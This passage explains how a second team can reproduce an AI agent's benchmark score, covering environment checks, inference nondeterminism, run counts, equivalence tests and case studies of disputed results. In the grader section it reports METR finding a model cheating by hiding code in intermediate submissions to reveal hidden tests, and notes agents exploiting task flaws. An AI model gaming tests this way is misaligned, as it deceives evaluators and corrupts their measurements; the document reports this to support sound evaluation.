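1. *Run the reference solutions.* For SWE-bench, these are the patches that the projects' own programmers wrote. Every one should pass. A failure means that something in the environment or the tests is broken, as with one astropy problem where a newer packaging tool printed a warning that made correct patches fail. The team should do this several times, with as many containers running at once as it plans to use later, because some faults appear only under load.
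2. *Measure what the reference solutions use.* When repairing Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues gave tasks that had too few resources at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. This is a minimum. An agent that explores the code and tries several fixes will often need more than a finished solution does.
3. *Run an agent that does nothing.* It should solve no problems. If an untouched project passes, the tests do not detect the bug, or the grader reports success by mistake. Poolside applies both checks when it builds training tasks, and keeps a task only if the reference solution passes and an empty one fails.
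4. *Look for leaks.* From inside a container, the team should try to list later versions of the code and open an outside website. Both attempts should fail.
5. *Count infrastructure errors.* The team runs an agent on some practice problems outside the 500 and records every container that fails to start, runs out of memory or loses its connection. It should count these separately from wrong answers.

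An acceptable error rate depends on the margin the team has set. If 5% of attempts crash, 25 problems are affected in each run. An agent that would have solved 70% of them loses 3.5 points, which is more than the 3-point margin in the company's specification. Most of the crashed attempts in Anthropic's experiment would have failed anyway, but the second team can't assume this about its own crashes.

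If a problem's reference solution fails, the team should list that problem among the exceptions in its plan. Any repair should be narrow. For example, one Django problem fails even with the correct patch because a database error occurs after the tests finish. Poolside ignores a database error there only if it exactly matches the known one and nothing else has failed.

An environment can pass all five checks and still have tests that are too strict, because a reference solution is only one of the possible correct answers.

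## Deciding how many runs are needed and whether two results agree

The second team has rebuilt and checked its environment, so it can start the runs it will compare with the company's. The first run probably won't produce exactly 350 solved problems. The company's five runs ranged from 344 to 356 with every setting unchanged, so a gap of a few problems means little, but a gap of 30 would be hard to attribute to chance. To judge gaps between those sizes, the team needs to know how much a score varies by chance.

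### Why identical requests give different outputs

The most obvious cause is sampling. The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

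The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor splits up each sum. The same request can therefore go through its additions in a different order at a busy hour than at a quiet one. Thinking Machines Lab shows that, for language models, differences in results come mostly from these changes in load and not, as is commonly thought, from parallel parts of the processor finishing in an unpredictable order. Running the same batch again gives exactly the same numbers.

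The rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After one token changes, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that a server produced one at a time with answers to the same requests in batches. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

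To measure how this affects scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a short mathematics exam, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. On MATH500, which has many more questions, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the variation almost disappeared on both tests.

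### What identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the processor adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. This method is slower because the fastest way to split a sum depends on how many requests there are. A job that took 26 seconds in normal mode took 55 seconds in the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

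*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS added the method to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and cut the average slowdown to 34%. Most tests took 25% to 45% longer than normal. SGLang also lets users supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so outputs are repeatable at temperatures above 0.

On a busy server, the slowdown can be greater. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, only one of which needed to be repeatable, the whole batch had to run in the slow mode, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size groups, and goes back to the last matching token when the check finds a difference. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches, and produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant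 inference.

A team should also test whether a deterministic mode works with its model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in two configurations each. It compared the raw numbers from which the software picks each token. With one Llama model, three of the four configurations produced no mismatches in any test. With a Gemma model, all four produced mismatches, even when only the batch had changed. Such a mismatch doesn't always change the text, but it means the mode cannot guarantee identical outputs.

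The second team can't use any of these methods on the company's model, because only the company controls the server. Determinism also wouldn't show the agent's usual score, which is what the team most needs to know. A deterministic run repeats one of many possible outcomes, so an agent that scores 71% on it might usually score 69%. Determinism is more useful for debugging, because the team can replay a failed attempt exactly.

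### How much agent scores vary between runs

Small differences have more chances to grow when a model acts as an agent, because each command it runs affects what it sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. This produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of an agent's attempt at a problem.

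Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness at its recommended temperature, with runs ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%. A company that ran it once could have published any figure in that range. The 12 combinations had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, so many of the 2-to-3-point improvements that papers report from single runs could be luck.

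One pair of attempts, both run at temperature 0, shows how this happens. The task was to change how Django's Paginator class works. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one attempt continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem. Across the study, two attempts at the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

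Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable. In all six pairings of model and harness, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as high as at the recommended temperature. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also scored much lower, falling from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. A team that lowers the temperature to make its results repeatable may therefore test a weaker system than the one in the claim. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adapts standard statistical methods to AI benchmarks, also advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

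These models are weaker than current frontier models, and a stronger agent may vary less. Devstral-2 solved 49% of the problems in all five attempts and 76% in at least one, so its results varied between attempts on about a quarter of the benchmark. An agent with fewer such problems will have steadier scores.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a score. *Prediction noise* arises because the same system can do better or worse on the same tasks. *Data noise* arises because the benchmark could have contained other tasks, which might have been easier or harder.

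More runs reduce prediction noise but leave data noise unchanged. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would give the same scores every time, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

The claim determines which of these uncertainties matters. "This agent can fix software bugs" is about bugs in general, so data noise matters. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and an agent that does well on one Django problem may do well on many. Such clusters of related tasks usually increase the uncertainty, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* provides formulas to account for them.

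The second team has a narrower question, which is whether it got the same result as the company on the same 500 problems. If these problems happen to be easy, they are easy for both teams, so the effect of choosing them cancels out and only prediction noise is left.

Let *n* be the number of tasks, *k* the number of runs, and *p*ᵢ the probability that the agent solves task *i* in a single attempt. The variance of a team's average score on these tasks is

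variance = (1/*n*²) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*k*

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of the variance. Tasks that the agent always solves (*p*ᵢ = 1) or never solves (*p*ᵢ = 0) add nothing to the sum. A task that it solves half the time adds the most, 0.25.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent always solves 200 of the 500 problems, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. It solves 300 on average, so its true score is 60%.

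1. Only the 200 uncertain problems add to the sum, which is 200 × 0.25 = 50.
2. For one run, the variance is 50/500² = 0.0002, and the standard error is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.
3. When two teams do one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 × √2 = 2.0 points. A 3-point gap is therefore 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.
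4. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points. A 3-point gap is now about 3.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The same 3-point gap is unremarkable after one run each and strong evidence of a real difference after five.

Many reports use the binomial formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the overall score and *n* is the number of problems. For a score of 60% on 500 problems, it gives 2.2 points per run instead of 1.4. The result is larger because the formula describes how scores would vary if every run used a new random set of problems, so it includes data noise. In this example, the total variance per problem is 0.24, of which 0.10 is prediction noise and 0.14 is data noise.

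A team that uses the binomial formula to compare two sets of runs on the same problems will dismiss real differences as chance. For two five-run averages near 70%, the formula puts the gap that chance would usually produce at under about 2.5 points, slightly less than the company's 3-point margin. For the agent in this example, the actual limit is about 1.8 points.

The fixed-task formula would understate the uncertainty in a claim about bugs in general. Even with unlimited runs, the agent's score would have a standard error of 1.7 points as an estimate of its performance on other problems of the same kind.

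The true *p*ᵢ are unknown, so a team estimates each one from the share of its runs that solved the problem. This makes the estimated variance slightly too small, and dividing by *k* − 1 instead of *k* corrects for it. The team therefore needs at least two runs, as well as the company's results for each problem. The company's five totals alone are a poor guide. Their standard deviation is 0.95 points, but with only five values the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.7.

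The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. A server fault that spoils 40 attempts on one afternoon breaks this assumption, and a team can suspect such a fault if its run totals vary much more than the formula predicts. More runs won't remove a constant difference between two teams' setups, such as a tighter memory limit on one team's machines.

### How many runs to plan

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference the team wants to be able to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues give the formula

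*k* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the difference. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They worked out the number of runs per agent for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their data:

| Difference to detect | *σ* = 0.7 points | *σ* = 1.5 points | *σ* = 1.8 points |
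|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. At $2.10 per attempt, the average in the earlier budget example, nine runs of 500 problems would cost about $9,450, and 36 runs would cost about $37,800. For the agent in the worked example and a claim with a 3-point margin, the formula gives four runs, so the company's choice of five was reasonable.

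A team comparing two models can detect smaller differences from the same runs by comparing the results problem by problem. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, an older set of 164 coding problems. If the team treats the two models' results as separate samples, the gap between their scores must reach 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models on each problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

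### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

A statistically non-significant result may mean little. When Epoch AI tested one model on GPQA-Diamond, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. The differences were not statistically significant on the benchmark's 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw variation of similar size even when it kept the same implementation.

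The test was too short to rule out that prompts change scores on this benchmark by several points. By the binomial formula, a single score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so a real 4-point effect would often go unnoticed. A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. Collecting less data makes a contradiction less likely, so if teams counted the lack of one as confirming a claim, they could confirm claims more easily by running fewer tests.

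An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the two results differ by at least the margin, and the team has to show otherwise. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends the standard version, called two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out that the second score is too low, and the other that it is too high. In practice the team can do both at once:

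1. Fix the margin *m* before the runs.
2. Calculate the difference *D* between the two teams' average scores.
3. Add the two teams' variances and take the square root, which gives the standard error of *D*.
4. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, *D* ± 1.645 standard errors.
5. If the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*, the results agree. If the whole interval lies outside that range, they disagree. Otherwise the question is still open.

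If the team has only the run totals, it needs a larger multiplier than 1.645 (1.86 for two sets of five runs) because the standard error itself is uncertain.

The table applies the test to several possible results, assuming a company score of 70%, a margin of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The fourth column shows the outcome of an ordinary significance test at the 5% level.

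| Second team's average | Runs by each team | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 1 | −3.3 to +3.3 | No | Open |
| 67.0% | 1 | −6.3 to +0.3 | No | Open |
| 68.4% | 5 | −3.1 to −0.1 | No | Open |
| 68.4% | 10 | −2.6 to −0.6 | Yes | Agree |
| 64.0% | 5 | −7.5 to −4.5 | Yes | Disagree |

With one run each, two teams can't establish agreement even if both get 70%. The 68.4% result is within the company's margin, so it confirmed the claim under the specification's simple rule. The equivalence test is stricter because it allows for a true gap wider than the measured one. After five runs each, a true gap of more than 3 points is still barely possible. A plan should therefore state both the margin and the rule the team will use.

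With ten runs each, the difference is statistically significant but small enough to count as agreement. Both can be true because enough data will reveal even a trivial difference, and the margin determines whether that difference matters. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. That margin matched the width of the benchmark's difficulty levels, but it would be far too wide for checking the company's 70%.

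If the agent's true score is the same for both teams, five runs each have about a 91% chance of establishing agreement within 3 points. If the true scores differ by 1 point, the chance falls to about 72%. For a 2-point margin and equal true scores, each team needs about nine runs to have an 80% chance, and for a 1-point margin about 35. (Singh's own planning formula gives lower numbers, but it allows for a miss in only one direction, so its nominal 80% is really about 60%.)

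The number of runs the company did limits what anyone else can establish. If it ran the benchmark only once, even a second team with unlimited runs would need a score within 0.7 points of the published one to show that the two agree within 3 points. When the result is inconclusive, the team can add runs, but it should decide in advance how many and when, because a team that keeps adding runs until it gets the test result it wants will eventually get it by luck.

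Few published claims of equivalence meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one that stores its parameters with fewer bits, performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also compared public results for 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models and found that the share of questions on which the two models differed was typically about five times the change in the overall score. The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those pairs the models got different questions right.

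Two systems can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones, though some of this difference is due to chance. In the worked example, two single runs of the same agent would disagree on about 100 of the 500 problems. The second team should compare how often its runs disagree with the company's results to how often they disagree with each other.

### When the ranking is less stable than the scores

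A ranking can change even when every score is fairly precise. Suppose two agents have true scores of 70% and 69%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. A single run will usually land within 3 points of an agent's true score, but the weaker agent will come out ahead in about 31% of single-run comparisons. Averaging five runs per agent lowers this to about 13%. On a leaderboard with many closely matched agents, many pairs could swap places.

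Sarkar checked this for the study's ranking of eight open models, which was by the consistency of their repeated answers and not by accuracy. The method was a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from its data:

1. Draw a random set of prompts from the original ones, allowing the same prompt to appear more than once.
2. Recalculate every model's score on that same set.
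3. Rank the models again.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each model keeps its original place.

The lowest-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the draws, and the model above it kept its rank in 86%. The four middle models each kept their rank in only 27% to 48% of the draws, and the top two each did so in 68%. The study could therefore identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. The top model's score of 0.96 was based on only three prompts, while the second model's 0.94 was based on 22.

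These percentages are not the probability that a model's rank is correct. They are also strict, since a model that drops one place counts the same as one that drops five. Models completed different sets of prompts, which made the comparison even less reliable. Sarkar found that the ranking also depended on a minor choice in the analysis. Some prompts appeared in more than one round of testing, and using another equally reasonable rule to choose the round changed the rank of three models.

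Singh found a similar problem in a controlled experiment on two methods for compressing models. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's parameters. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample from the same collection changed which method scored higher.

Sarkar's bootstrap resamples the prompts, so it shows how the ranking might change with other prompts of the same kind. Two teams that share a fixed set of tasks should resample the runs instead. If an order holds in only 60% of the resamples, a second team that finds the reverse order has not contradicted the first. Sarkar suggests reading a small ranking as three groups: clearly good, clearly bad and undetermined. Most of the eight models were undetermined.

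## Tracing the cause when two teams get different scores

Suppose the second team used its own harness and averaged 64% over five runs. The equivalence test shows that this result disagrees with the company's 70%, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be the grader, the harness, the containers, the model, or a bug on either side.

### How often published scores hold up

Independent teams can mostly reproduce the scores developers report on a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight companies and compared the published GPQA-Diamond score with the result of its own runs.

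| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed.

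None of the differences is statistically significant, but with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could have overstated its score by 3 points without the difference reaching significance. The small size of the gaps is more convincing, since the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average and no gap reached 3 points.

GPQA-Diamond results are relatively easy to reproduce. The model reads a multiple-choice question and writes an answer, so a second team has no containers to rebuild or tools to match, and the grader only has to find a letter. Tests of agents leave far more room for scores to differ. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per company.

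### Errors to fix and choices to report

Simple tests can still go wrong. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes an example from October and November 2024, when the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They were preparing for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called.

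One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But Singapore's score was 89.9%, 4.9 points below the UK's and 6.5 below the US's.

The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two causes, the rule for extracting the answer from the model's text and the token limit on the model's reasoning. A correct solution can be scored as wrong if the model ends with "so she has 42 apples left" but the rule only matches a bare number after "the answer is", or if the limit cuts off the reasoning just before the model states its answer.

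After the repairs, Singapore scored 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the UK and the US may come from their different sets of examples, but the institutes did not test this.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes differed on purpose. This benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes an answer up. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

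| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 |

The software worked as each team intended, so there was no bug to fix. The US score is better evidence of what the model can do with careful prompting, and the UK score of what it does with little help. Singapore AISI suggests reporting the spread of results across prompting strategies. The US team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the table does not show which change helped.

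To tell an error from a choice, it helps to ask whether the team would have kept the setting if it had known the effect. Singapore's parsing rule was an error because the team did not intend to mark correct answers wrong. A token limit is a choice if the team wants to measure performance at that budget, and an error if the team did not notice that the limit cut off answers. The teams also discussed agreeing on methods in advance through preregistration, which the Network's best-practice document now recommends.

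### What the Network found when it tested agents

The Network's third joint exercise focused on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which was done by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. For the cybersecurity part, testers ran two open-weight models, labelled Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. They ran ten attempts at each puzzle and changed one setting at a time.

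Changing the prompt had no statistically significant effect overall, although average scores fell on Intercode, the easier set. Model E solved 67.5% of tasks with the standard prompt and about 62% to 63% with two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. Model F fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one of these prompts and to 50.8% with the other. Intercode has only 79 tasks, so a 5-point drop is about four tasks, and the exercise was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

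The temperature results show why it helps to check a report's summary against its detailed data. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues find that Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F did not. Their summary of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the summary's version. The detailed analysis is probably right, because its figures show Model E's average score falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

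Faults in the virtual machines, the simulated computers in which the agents worked, were a more serious problem. A search of the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Two tasks show what these faults looked like:

- Task 7 required a file from the internet. The agents could not reach the address from inside the environment, although a person could open the file in an ordinary browser. Both models failed all ten attempts.
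- The instructions for Task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A matching phrase does not prove that the fault caused the failure, and the researchers believe that stronger models could have worked around many of the faults. Still, a language model that scanned the transcripts flagged problems with internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 "hard" tasks and in very few of the easy ones. The researchers called a task hard if the agents usually failed it, so some tasks may have been labeled hard only because they were broken.

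A shared fault doesn't necessarily cancel out when teams compare two models. Model F gave up on about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E rarely gave up. A model that keeps trying has more chances to work around a missing file, so the same fault can lower one model's score more than the other's.

### When graders disagree

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and two language models graded the agents' transcripts.

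The graders often disagreed with the people. Depending on the language, the disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% for one grader and from 23% to 41% for the other. UK AISI puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. Seah and colleagues give several reasons:

- Some graders misjudged the task. In one, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless.
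- Some applied a different standard. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied. Some graders passed it because it had not finished.
- Some contradicted themselves. One grader noted that the agent had started the task and then recorded an "outright refusal".

Disagreements between a model grader and people change the overall score only if more go one way than the other. A 23% disagreement rate is about 36 of the 156 tasks. If the grader passed all 36 and people failed them, the grader's pass rate would be 23 points higher. If the disagreements split evenly, the two pass rates would be identical, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. In most languages the graders were more lenient than people, but both graders were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A team that replaces people with a model grader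 should therefore report how many disagreements went each way.

The human judgments were also an imperfect standard. Annotators sometimes reached different conclusions about the same transcript. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail, while others marked the task as impossible to assess, which excluded it from the disagreement rate.

Human judgment also affects tests with automatic graders, because someone has to decide whether a passing solution was legitimate. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR reviews the attempts behind its time-horizon estimates. An agent makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in total. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag attempts that may have exploited a flaw, and several reviewers then decide which successes to disallow. This review cut GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6.

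With GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the choice of rule mattered even more. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The same attempts gave three very different estimates:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
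|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the long tasks count as successes, the curve may not reach 50% within the range of the tasks, in which case the time horizon is an extrapolation. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, so little data constrains the curve at those lengths. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

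Two teams could therefore have identical transcripts and report 11 hours and 270 hours without either making an arithmetic mistake. A second team needs the list of disallowed attempts and the reasons for each decision, as well as the final figure.

### Recovering a setup that nobody documented

Sometimes a second team can't reproduce a score because it lacks the developer's harness. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, at high reasoning effort, the smaller model scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified and the larger one 62.4%. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a different harness, gpt-oss-120b scored only 26%. Anyone could download the models, but OpenAI had published neither the harness nor a full description of the tools.

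*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports a clue to why the scores differed. In the logs behind the leaderboard score, the larger model had called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness did not offer it. This looked like a hallucination, but the model had probably learned to use the tool in training.

Mavrin used this behavior to find the other tools:

1. Give the smaller model pieces of reasoning from earlier logs, with no tools defined, and record which tools it tries to call.
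2. Ask it to list and describe its tools.
3. Compare the descriptions with the calls, and keep only the tools that it actually uses.

The comparison was necessary because more than 170 tools appeared in the model's answers, most of them very rarely. A tool for deleting files appeared in about 9% of the answers, but the model never called it. The tools that remained after the comparison let the model list a directory, search the code, open a file, apply a patch and run commands.

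The format of the conversation mattered too. OpenAI had trained the models on its own message format, called Harmony, but the software that runs them usually converts messages to a more common format. Mavrin wrote a harness that uses Harmony directly. OpenAI's documentation puts the tool descriptions in a block of instructions named the developer message, but the model called the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved the descriptions to another block, the system message.

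With these changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort, compared with the published 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with 53.2%. On the AIME 2025 exam, it scored 91.7% with tools, compared with 90.4%.

Mavrin calls this the first independent reproduction of the scores. By the definitions used here, it is closer to a replication, because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the rebuilt harness matches the original. The 60.4% score has a 95% confidence interval of 56.2% to 64.8%, so the near-exact match is partly luck. Mavrin also retried attempts that overflowed the model's context window at high effort, and OpenAI may have handled those differently. But three close matches under different conditions would be unlikely if the rebuilt setup were badly wrong.

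Mavrin did not report separate scores for the new tools and the new format, so the study does not show how much each contributed. Mavrin also did not rerun the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, but attributes its 36-point gap to the harness. That is plausible given the 860 failed calls, but a direct test would require running the model in both harnesses.

### Reflection 70B and o3

Two older disputes show how much harder the search becomes when outsiders cannot be sure which model produced the original score.

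On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with additional training. Outside testers could not reproduce its reported scores. Davison notes in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer apologized five days after the announcement.

VentureBeat (2024) reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied data for the model, published the weights, training data and evaluation code about a month after the launch. Chaudhary had found that a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an outside service had inflated two scores. After the correction, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Four other scores moved by 2.5 points or less,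 two of them upward.

The bug explains the largest changes, but it doesn't show which model was running in September. Some users had seen signs that the public service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. One skeptic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved the same way, and the weights published in October cannot rule that out. Saved outputs from the original benchmark runs would have let outsiders check at least the scoring.

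Two teams can get different scores without any known bug, as in the dispute over OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the model and got about 10%.

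Several things had changed between the two tests:

- *The model.* OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, that the released o3 was not the model it had tested in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse on that benchmark too.
- *The budget.* BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".
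- *The problems.* In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the researchers explain that they used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.
- *The harness.* Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI's internal harness may have been more powerful, but it had no way to check.

The model certainly changed, and Chen's statement makes it very likely that the budget did too. Nobody has shown how many of the 15 points each change accounts for, and outsiders cannot find out because OpenAI never released the December model. The two results don't contradict each other. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December announcement also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the headlines used the higher one.

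Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had also commissioned and paid for the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. This gave critics a reason to suspect the 25% score, but the gap between the two scores is not evidence of cheating, since the known differences could explain it.

### An order of diagnosis

The second team, which got 64%, is in a better position because the company still serves the snapshot and has published its harness and its 2,500 patches. It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new runs.

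The team should first save a dated copy of the claim, because published figures can change. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found that the score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours and was 83% the next day.

**Compare the transcripts.** A gap of 6 points is 30 problems out of 500. The team lists the problems that the company's agent usually solved and its own usually did not, and reads how its attempts ended:

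- An empty or cut-off answer suggests a token limit or a fault at the host.
- A missing file or a failed download suggests the test environment.
- Calls to a tool that does not exist suggest the harness.
- A refusal suggests the safeguards or the wording of the prompt.
- A patch that looks correct but fails suggests the grader.

Reading transcripts can suggest a cause but not confirm it, because an agent can run into a fault and still fail for another reason. If many attempts ended in crashes or missing files, the teams should exchange container images before harnesses, since a broken environment would distort any comparison of the harnesses.

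**Regrade the same outputs.** Each team runs its grader on both sets of patches. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Company's grader | Second team's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Company's patches | 70% | 69% |
| Second team's patches | 65% | 64% |

Let *S*(*C*, *c*) be the score of the company's patches under the company's grader, and *S*(*T*, *t*) the score of the second team's patches under its own. The gap then splits into two parts:

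*S*(*C*, *c*) − *S*(*T*, *t*) = [*S*(*C*, *c*) − *S*(*C*, *t*)] + [*S*(*C*, *t*) − *S*(*T*, *t*)]

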